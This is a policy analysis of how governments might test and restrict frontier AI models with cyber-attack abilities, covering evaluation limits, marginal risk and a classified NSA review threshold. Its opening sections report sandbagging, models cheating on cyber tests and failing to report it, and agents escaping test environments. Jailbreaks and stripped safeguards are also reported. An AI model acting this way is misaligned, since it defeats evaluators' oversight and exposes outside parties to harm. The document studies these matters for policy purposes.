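A model might also recognise that it is being tested and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2026, AISI found that an AI agent called OpenClaw, which it had placed in an isolated test environment, could identify the institute by name, infer who one of its human operators was and reconstruct part of its research history. The experiment did not show the agent underperforming, but it weakens any assurance based on the assumption that a model can't tell a test from real use.

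### Conditions that make a model look more dangerous

A model may score higher on a test if it saw the material in training, because it may remember answers it could not have worked out. This risk is highest for public benchmarks. ExploitBench uses real browser flaws found since 2023, and a model trained in 2026 may have read about some of them. Private tasks reduce this problem but make the results harder for outsiders to check.

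A model can also pass a test by cheating, which is worrying in itself but does not show that the model has the skill being tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes broke the rules of a cyber test, for example by searching the internet for the solution or probing the scoring software. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked. AISI reads the records of its published evaluations by hand and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated its results.

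Testing a model without internet access can understate its capabilities, because a real attacker would have access, while allowing it can overstate them, because the model can look up answers. AISI used to allow internet access in some tests, until agents in one evaluation took action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter controls, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. Scores from before and after the change are therefore not fully comparable, even where the budget and tools are the same.

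The lack of defenders probably causes the largest overstatement. On The Last Ones, nobody responds to the attack and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no security team watched for intruders. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

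The network was also unrealistic in having no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems. The effect of these gaps is harder to judge, because such features might confuse a model but might also give it easier ways in. The same official thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many companies' networks.

Because safeguards were off, the result also overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the public version of either Astra model. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable for the models' underlying ability, since a larger budget or better tools could improve their performance. The description does not apply to their chances against a company with a security team on duty, which AISI has not yet tested.

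## When does a dangerous capability become a national-security risk?

Testers have shown that GPT-6 Astra can break into a well-protected simulated network. An official who wants to restrict exports of such a model still has to establish five things:

1. The model has the dangerous ability outside the test as well.
2. A hostile user can reach that ability despite the safeguards.
3. That user could not get the same help elsewhere.
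4. The harm would be grave.
5. A restriction would reduce it.

If any of these is false, the case for an export restriction fails, although the model may still call for some other response.

Gupta and Reddie set a lower threshold. They define AI weaponisation to include an "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, so a system that can attack previously unknown software flaws would qualify whatever its developer intended. They argue that intent is hard to prove and that proving it is not enough for prevention. Their definition is a good guide to which models need examining, but if it were used to decide which models to restrict, it would also cover the subscription that the Toronto hospital in the earlier example uses to check its own systems.

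### How each step can fail

The ability may not be real, because a model can score well by remembering answers or by cheating.

Even if a dangerous capability is real, a hostile user may be unable to reach it. An attacker will struggle to get access if the developer serves only institutions it has inspected, unless someone steals the weights or a partner shares its access. But safeguards can also look stricter than they are. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI set it ten tasks in building attacks on a browser component without stating a malicious purpose. According to the technology news site DIGIT, jailbreaks for the model were reportedly circulating on Russian-language hacking forums within days of its release.

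A model may cause real harm without gravely harming a whole country. After Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Such an attack could ruin a small firm. It becomes a national problem if attackers can repeat it across thousands of firms, or if a weak system runs a power station. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI-assisted campaigns have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords.

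Finally, a restriction may fail to address the source of the harm. In July 2026, several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. A licence requirement for foreign customers would not have prevented this, because no customer was involved. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the case to argue that much near-term risk lies in how developers deploy and contain their models. In the autumn, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. No restriction on American models could have prevented these breaches. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which relays the reports, treats the breaches as an early warning.

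Doubts about the steps add up. If an official is 80 per cent sure of each of the five steps, and the doubts are independent, the official can be only 33 per cent sure that all five hold.

### Marginal risk in numbers

A simple formula expresses marginal risk, the harm that a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools:

marginal risk = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance with the best alternative) × harm per success

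This example uses the hypothetical flaw-finding model again, with invented numbers. Hostile groups attack hospitals and utilities 200 times a year, and each successful attack does $5 million of harm. If 2 per cent of attacks succeed with the best alternative tool and 6 per cent would succeed with the model, the marginal risk is 200 × 0.04 × $5 million, or $40 million a year.

Then another developer publishes an open-weight model. The table gives the results for a new model that is slightly weaker than the original and for one that is equally capable.

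| Best alternative (all numbers invented) | Chance with the model | Chance with the alternative | Marginal risk per year | Total expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tools | 6% | 2% | $40 million | $60 million |
| Slightly weaker open-weight model | 6% | 5% | $10 million | $60 million |
| Equally able open-weight model | 6% | 6% | $0 | $60 million |

At first, a perfectly effective restriction would have cut the total harm from $60 million to $20 million. Once attackers can download an equally capable model, restricting the original no longer reduces the harm, even though the hospitals are no safer than before.

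Marginal risk should be measured against the best alternative that the attacker can use. An open-weight model can therefore carry a high marginal risk even if a hosted model of the same ability came out first, because the hosted model's strong safeguards may prevent the attacker from using it.

The formula also assumes that the model does not change the number of attempts, which may be wrong if attacks become cheap. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave a small Chinese model public information about two known flaws. The model combined them into a working attack in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a person's attention. If the low cost raised attempts in the example from 200 to 300 a year, total harm would be $90 million with the model and $20 million without it. The marginal risk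 would then be $70 million instead of $40 million.

Officials will never know most of these numbers well, because they have to guess the number of future attempts and the harm from one success can vary enormously. They can learn most about the difference in the middle of the formula, because testers can give the model and its rivals the same tasks.

### How far behind the alternatives are

CAISI measures that difference as the number of months between a Chinese model's release and that of the American model closest to it in ability.

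CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, was about eight months behind the US frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results, so its estimate deserves more trust than one based on tests the developer selected.

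Early reports also overstated GLM-5.2's cyber ability. While the June controls were in force, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two outside evaluations had found the model on par with leading American models at security work. Two weeks later, CAISI placed its cyber ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On browser attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available points, against 57 per cent for Mythos Preview. Someone who relied on the June reports would have thought the United States had no lead left to protect.

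The next version, GLM-5.3, came closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because it was so good at exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) judged the model comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 built complete browser attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and this is one public benchmark, so the comparison is better evidence about browser attacks than about cyber ability in general.

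| Chinese model | What testers compared | Similar American model | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | GPT-5 | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | Opus 4.6 | About 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Building cyber-attacks | Mythos Preview | About 5 | Fasano and colleagues |

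In 2025, AISI's internal tests put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind in cybersecurity, so the lag has probably shrunk. The House Homeland Security Committee goes further, writing that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. Its main evidence is that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, which suggests a lead of about five months on that skill. But American developers also had newer models by then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article adds a forecast, based partly on reports of delayed releases, that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented American chips.

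A restriction on an American model is therefore likely to delay attackers' access to the capability by months. In the invented example, if an equally capable open-weight model appears six months after the American model's release, a perfect restriction from the first day prevents $20 million of harm. If officials wait two months, the restriction prevents about $13 million, and even less if some attackers use stolen or disguised accounts.

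A restriction could gain more time if it also slowed the imitators. The House committee says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, which they could use for distillation. Cutting off those outputs might lengthen the lag, but nobody has published a good estimate of by how much. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected distillation in GLM-5.2 because its answers were unusually similar to those of American models, though, as DIGIT notes, the similarity doesn't establish that distillation happened. A licence requirement for foreigners also does little to stop foreign users who already pose as Americans.

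### What defenders can do with the months

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

After a flaw is found, someone has to write and test a correction, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that frontier models already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If there are 10,000 flaws and defenders can fix 1,500 a month, for example, 4,000 will still be open if an equally capable open-weight model arrives after four months, but none will be if it arrives after seven. AISI estimates that recent open-weight models lag frontier models by four to seven months, so the same restriction could give defenders either too little time or just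 enough.

A published patch also helps attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. The $20.40 attack in Anthropic's test began with this kind of public information. An organisation that takes six months to install updates therefore gains little when a flaw is discovered early.

Some of the most useful preparation requires no frontier model. Organisations can change default passwords, close services left open to the internet and watch their networks more carefully. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that attacks by the models of that time were noisy and fairly easy to detect, though attacks by newer models may be quieter.

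The months of delay are also more useful if defenders can still use the restricted model. A ban on all foreign users gives American companies time to prepare but withholds the model from the Toronto hospital, which will have to defend against the same open-weight model when it arrives. A staged release to vetted defenders at home and abroad would make better use of the delay.

Officials who use export controls to gain time should be able to say what they want the time for. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow its own AI development, and getting no clear answer. Export controls raise the same difficulty if their purpose is simply to stay ahead, because that purpose is never achieved. If the purpose is to let software companies repair a particular set of flaws, the government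 can lift the restriction when they have finished, or when an equally able model makes it pointless.

### Three kinds of safeguard failure

When someone gets past a model's safeguards, officials need to know whether they are dealing with an isolated jailbreak, a fault the developer can fix, or a capability that no safeguard contains. They cannot tell which from a single demonstration.

An isolated jailbreak releases only one behaviour, so Anthropic would call it narrow. Testers can check this by trying the technique on many forbidden tasks. They can also give the same tasks to weaker models to see whether the results are available elsewhere. They should read the answers too, because a model can comply without being much help. GLM-5.2's answers, for example, often became less detailed when CAISI used public jailbreaks on it. If the technique proves narrow and its results are available elsewhere,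 an export restriction would be disproportionate, and the developer can instead fix the problem in a routine update and inform the government.

A repairable fault may expose many dangerous abilities, but the developer can remove its cause. For example, a filter might fail to inspect text in a certain format. To confirm the repair, outsiders retest the model with the original technique and variations on it, and check that harmless requests still get through. Until the model passes, the provider can switch off the affected function or limit it to known customers. If the government also restricts access, it should lift the restriction at that point. Anthropic says that the Fable 5 jailbreak was narrow and that a new filter fixed it.

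A repair doesn't have to be perfect if the provider can identify attackers. Suppose a filter independently blocks each attempt with 99 per cent probability. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If the provider closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Attackers can open new accounts, so closing accounts works only as well as the provider's identity checks.

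A capability is uncontained when new testers keep finding ways to reach it with little effort after each fix. It is also uncontained if the provider can't tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, which is a particular problem in cybersecurity because defenders also write attack code to test their own systems. For a hosted model, the sensible response is to limit access to vetted institutions, since the provider can't reliably filter requests.

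Open-weight models with dangerous abilities almost always belong in this category. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, using simple techniques that never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models. Those rates come from a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but they matter less than how easily the safeguards can be removed altogether. Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities, and the House committee puts the computing cost of stripping them at a few thousand dollars. A government can try to stop a developer from publishing such weights, but once they are published it can only help defenders prepare.

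### The costs of being wrong

If officials fail to restrict a dangerous model, attackers may use it to break into hospitals, banks or power companies. Officials cannot reverse that mistake once the weights are public, so they should accept weaker evidence for delaying publication than for suspending a hosted service.

If officials restrict a model needlessly, defenders lose a tool and may miss flaws they would otherwise have found. If an attacker exploits such a flaw months later, few people will trace the attack to a licence requirement. Officials can therefore expect more blame for an attack that used an unrestricted model than for one that a restricted model could have prevented, and this may bias them towards restriction.

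The two costs determine how sure officials need to be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that missing a real threat would cost $190 million and a short, needless restriction would cost $10 million. Restriction then has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of a real threat is above 5 per cent, so the official who was 33 per cent sure of all five steps should restrict. If the restriction lasts so long that a needless one would also cost $190 million, the break-even point rises to 50 per cent, and the same official should lift it. Weak evidence can justify a brief pause while testers investigate, but officials need stronger evidence to keep the restriction in place.

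Needless restrictions may also send customers to Chinese models, and many have already switched. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of OpenRouter's American traffic, measured in tokens. The share could be lower among American companies generally, because OpenRouter's customers may be unusually sensitive to price. It could also be higher, because the data leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

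Export controls are probably not the main reason American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, told the House committee's investigators that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Still, a sudden suspension of an American model gives customers another reason to prefer one that nobody can switch off. Once customers run a Chinese model themselves, the American government can't restrict their access or ask a provider to report malicious use. These customers may still face political risk, since Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

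One response is to offer customers American open-weight models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies legal protection to cooperate on security if they regularly publish capable models that have passed independent risk tests. These models would have to be good enough to beat the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The institute believes models can meet both conditions, but only within a narrow range. A model that only equals the best Chinese open-weight model adds almost no marginal risk, but gives customers little reason to switch unless it is cheaper or more trustworthy. A much stronger model would attract customers, but could also give attackers capabilities they don't already have.

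### Small increases and a rising total

Critics of marginal risk can object that it allows danger to rise steadily. Suppose the government accepts any model that adds less than $15 million a year to expected harm. In the invented example, four developers release models in turn, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point. Each passes because it adds only $10 million, but together they raise the chance from 2 per cent to 6 and triple the expected harm, from $20 million to $60 million a year.

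Officials can guard against this by also comparing every model with the tools that existed on a fixed date. The second release in the example already adds $20 million when measured against the original 2 per cent, so it fails. With this comparison, officials would see the rise while they could still act on it.

When judging how much risk a model adds, the government should also ignore alternatives that it could restrict. Suppose two American companies each host a model with a 6 per cent chance of success, while everything else offers 2 per cent. Each company can say that its model adds nothing, because the other's is just as good. But the government can restrict both, and together they add $40 million a year. Anthropic relied partly on this kind of comparison in its defence in June, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. That was a good argument against restricting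 only Anthropic, but a poor one against restricting both companies. Its comparison with the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was a stronger argument against restricting both, because the Commerce Department could not have withdrawn Kimi.

Even with these corrections, officials may find that total risk is rising and that restricting the latest American model would not reduce it. If an equally capable model is free to download, refusing to license the American one would mainly deny it to customers who obey the law. Slowing the growth in risk would require rules that cover all the leading developers, agreements with the governments that host them, or faster repair of the systems under attack.

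## Should the threshold be public or classified?

BIS printed its compute threshold in the regulations, so any developer could check a model against it. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Under the order, officials test how well a model can attack computer systems, but both the test and the threshold score are classified.

### The steps in the order

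Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), consulting other offices, develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
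2. The Director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
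4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. On a strict reading, its Director sets only the threshold, and the order doesn't say who applies it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the Director both jobs.

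The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to the partners. Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does, and he did not say what happens if the testers need more time.

The benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus, but was poor at finding software flaws, would fall below the threshold. The sponsors of the ENFORCE Act listed biological weapons alongside cyber-attacks. The benchmark also doesn't assess a developer's customers, so it can't establish the risk of diversion that the military-intelligence rule requires.

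### Voluntary in law

The order does not make the review compulsory. It lists things that developers "would be able to" do, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some trade coverage nevertheless describes the review as compulsory. Park, in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*, writes that the framework "mandates" a 30-day access period and calls this a requirement, although the same sentence calls the access voluntary.

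Earlier drafts may partly explain the confusion. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a version Trump declined to sign in May had a 90-day window, and that an early draft would have made the review mandatory.

Developers still have reasons to take part. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Section 3(c) also limits only what section 3 authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's power to require export licences. A developer can therefore lawfully release a covered model without showing it to the government, but can't be sure that BIS won't restrict it, as Kessler told Congress.

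### What has come out since

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft and that the official would not describe its contents. The official added that the White House would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

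Officials briefed companies on the framework the next day. Attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Attending the briefing doesn't commit a company to the review, and the government has published no list of participants.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the meetings, reports that a covered model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If this account is right, even the companies at the meetings did not learn where the threshold lies. In mid-August, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that officials were still working on testing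 standards and on the roles of NIST and CISA.

The framework introduced the exclusion of open-weight models; the order makes no distinction between open and closed models. The exclusion changes little for a model like Kimi K3, because the NSA can download the weights and test them without asking anyone. It matters more for an American model whose developer has yet to publish the weights, which is when a test would be most useful. A developer could also avoid the review by choosing to publish the weights. Officials told companies that they might extend the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*), but they have announced no decision.

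A secret threshold tends to widen the NSA's access to AI models. The order provides for access only to covered models, but a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell which of its models are covered, so the NSA has to examine every plausible candidate to find out. The agency appears to want more access than the order offers. Its deputy director said in late August that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

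Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's complaint that officials are choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of them:

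- a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from 24 May, which the government cites as its record of the framework's legal authority;
- 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

The earliest of these messages dates from 25 June, five weeks before officials finished the framework, so officials were already approving partners while the rules for choosing them were still in draft. To withhold the framework itself, the government relied partly on an exemption that protects properly classified records, and warned that disclosure could do "grave damage" to national security. This seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain some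 classified passages, but the government said it could not release any part separately.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers can train a model to get a chosen score on a test they have seen. Suppose the NSA published 50 break-in tasks and set the threshold at 25. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail those tasks while keeping its ability to do similar ones. Another could train its model to pass them in order to impress customers. Either way, the score would be a poor measure of how the model would perform against a real network.

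Developers have little reason to attempt the first kind of cheating under the present order, because they can decline the review. Such cheating would become a serious problem if the threshold triggered a legal duty.

Publishing a test can also reveal what its makers know. If the NSA built its benchmark on unpatched software flaws, publication would expose those flaws to attackers. Even the threshold alone might suggest to a foreign intelligence service which attacks the United States doubts it can stop. A columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities. That head start could help with both attack and defense, the columnist says, and the government would want to keep it private anyway.

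Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, raises a different objection, that a regulatory regime "would be obsolete 48 hours after" officials completed it, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This is a reason to make a threshold easy to change, but not to classify it, since officials can publish a number and later replace it.

These arguments justify hiding the tasks, the testing methods and perhaps the exact score, but not how long a review may last, who can become a trusted partner or how a developer can contest a finding. Knowing those rules wouldn't help a developer train a model to game the tests.

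### Reasons for publication

The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that with classified criteria, developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet the threshold. Developers book computing time, sign up customers and set launch dates months before a model is ready, so a company that learns in the last month that its model is covered may have to postpone a launch it has already promised to customers.

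Publication also lets outsiders check whether the government treats competitors alike. If two models had the same score and officials designated only one, nobody without access to the classified results could tell. This is a particular concern because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, told The Register that involving officials in the choice of early customers could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. Nothing public shows that the NSA has used its threshold this way, but it couldn't easily disprove an accusation that it had.

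Secrecy also favours companies that have been through the process before. Suppose the classified scale runs from 0 to 100 and a developer can estimate a model's position on it from in-house tests. Each answer of "covered" or "not covered" can halve the range in which the threshold might lie, so five well-chosen models would narrow it from 100 points to about 3. Real submissions would be less informative, and the NSA might move the threshold. A company that submits every few months would still learn roughly where the threshold is, an advantage a new competitor would lack.

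Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. AISI disclosed the configuration error in its Zero Energy test, so readers could adjust their view of the results. A similar error in the NSA's benchmark might push a model over the threshold without anyone outside the government finding out. The Federation of American Scientists criticizes the NSA Director's two roles on these grounds, arguing that nobody with the relevant expertise is outside the process to catch errors.

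The public also has fewer independent results to compare. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI did publish assessments of two Chinese models in July, a month after the order.

Foreign developers also have reason to be cautious because, as Ropes & Gray points out, their own governments may object if they give unreleased models to an American intelligence agency for a secret test. A published standard would at least let a French company, for example, run much of the assessment in France.

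### A public screen with a classified test behind it

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, Tech Policy Press, 2026) proposes that the government publish a screen, based on training compute or capability, that developers could use to tell whether their models would face review. The tests used in the review would stay classified. De Mooy points to the old controls on computers and encryption, for which officials published the limits but kept their assessment methods secret.

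The screen should be fairly loose, since a model flagged needlessly only has to take a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers release 40 notable models in a year and that five exceed the classified threshold. A loose screen might flag 15 models, including all five, so ten would be tested unnecessarily. A strict screen might flag six, including only four of the five. That would avoid eight unnecessary tests, but one model above the threshold would be released without being tested.

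Officials would also have to update the screen often. A screen that flagged any model able to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, would have flagged only Mythos Preview in April. By August it would have flagged at least five publicly available models, including one that anyone could download. Cairncross is right that a fixed rule would quickly become outdated, but a screen for a voluntary review isn't binding, so officials could probably revise it every few months by posting a new version.

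Developers could try to stay just under a public screen, for example by splitting up training or improving a model after the count is complete. De Mooy would therefore have officials look for significant changes after training, collect incident reports and consider how widely a developer plans to release a model, including whether it will publish the weights. These additions would catch more evasion but make the screen harder to apply in advance, which was the main reason for having one. A workable compromise is to decide most cases by the published number and let officials call in a model below it for review if they give written reasons. Under a voluntary framework, however, the developer could refuse.

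Much of De Mooy's proposal concerns procedure. She would set a maximum period for review, after which the developer could release the model by default. Officials would have to reach one of five outcomes:

- release;
- release with conditions;
- limited deployment;
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence;
- a restriction under a legal power that they name.

Each would come with written reasons, and a developer could appeal to another government authority. The public would get annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. She also wants published criteria for trusted partners and unclassified summaries for Congress.

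Releasing models by default carries some risk, because an understaffed testing body might run out of time on the most complicated ones. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But De Mooy would let officials restrict a model after the deadline if they named their legal authority and explained why. That puts the burden of a late test on the government, which controls how many testers it hires.

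### An outside check on the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the benchmark classified and having third parties assess models against it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as the assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

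This would make errors easier to find without revealing the tasks. But the assessors would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because the centres work under Defense Department contracts and the NSA is part of that department. An assessor might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong. The government could reduce this problem by sending the assessor's report to an office outside the department, such as one in Commerce, before the NSA Director decides.

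Under the federation's second, simpler reform, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional electricity company could then see whether it qualified for early access, instead of relying on a developer to nominate it. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark. The government says it derived the present lists from companies' confidential customer records, which is a reason to withhold the names but not the criteria.

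### What a developer would have known in May 2026

Suppose an American developer was finishing a hosted model in May 2026 for release in June, and its own tests put the model close to Mythos Preview. It could have asked CAISI for a test. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported on 5 May that the three companies had signed testing agreements, following OpenAI and Anthropic, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. But the developer could not have learned from any published score whether officials would object to the release. It would also have read in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) and elsewhere that the White House was considering a formal government review of new models.

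The table compares that position with what the developer would have known if each alternative had already been in force.

| Arrangement | Would the developer know that its model faced review? | What else would it know? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual position in May | No | CAISI would test the model by agreement |
| Classified threshold, as in the order | Only by asking the government | Access could last up to 30 days before release to partners |
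| Classified threshold with the federation's reforms | Only by asking the government | An outside assessor would check the result, and customers could see whether they qualified as partners |
| Public screen with De Mooy's procedures | Yes, probably before training ended | The latest date for a decision, the possible outcomes and the route of appeal |
| Fully public test and threshold | Yes, by running the test itself | Its likely result, though rivals could train against the test |

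The public screen would have helped most with planning, while revealing little secret information. The developer could have allowed a month for the review and warned its customers without learning anything about the NSA's tasks.

None of the arrangements would have ruled out an order like the one Anthropic received. A covered model qualifies for a review, but Lutnick relied on export powers that the order creating that review left intact. Amazon's researchers also bypassed Fable 5's safeguards after its release, so officials might have reversed even a favourable decision made in May. Under De Mooy's procedures, officials could still have restricted the model in June, but they would have had to give Anthropic the evidence, the standard they were applying and the steps needed to lift the restriction.

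## Which agencies decide what in the United States?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed, eased and withdrew the restrictions on Anthropic's models with three letters in 18 days. An exporter applying for an ordinary licence may have to satisfy four departments, and any of them can take a disagreement as far as the President. Lutnick could move faster because US law divides authority over exports by type of decision, and an is-informed letter involves the fewest people.

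### Five decisions and who holds them

| Decision | Who holds it | Instrument | Role of other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | CAISI | Voluntary agreement with the developer | The NSA sets the classified cyber threshold |
| Listing an emerging technology | The President leads the identification and Commerce writes the control | Section 4817 of ECRA and a published rule | Defense, Energy and State help identify the technology |
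| Granting a licence | Commerce | Executive Order 12981 and part 750 of the EAR | Defense, Energy and State can review any application and appeal |
| Sending an is-informed letter | Commerce | Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, or section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA | None required, according to BIS |
| Lifting a restriction imposed by letter | Commerce | A further letter | None required, on the same view |

CAISI can test a model but can't restrict one. A CAISI finding that a model is dangerous has no legal effect until the Secretary or BIS acts on it.

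Congress meant agencies to decide jointly what goes on the export control list. Under section 4814 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the President relies on Commerce, Defense, State, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and others to "review and approve" the criteria for adding and removing items. For emerging technologies, Commerce decides how strict the control should be in coordination with Defense and State, according to FindLaw's copy of section 4817.

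A developer can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the list applies to its product. BIS commits to answering classification requests within 14 days and requests for advisory opinions within 30, under its *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* (part 750). A classification identifies the right list entry, if there is one, but not whether BIS is about to send a letter.

The process for lifting a restriction depends on how it was imposed. When a company on the Entity List asks BIS to remove it, the chair of the End-User Review Committee sends the request to all the member agencies, which vote on it. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to more senior officials, according to the copy of the rules at CustomsMobile. Anthropic had no such committee to petition, so it had to persuade the department that had written to it.

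### An ordinary licence application

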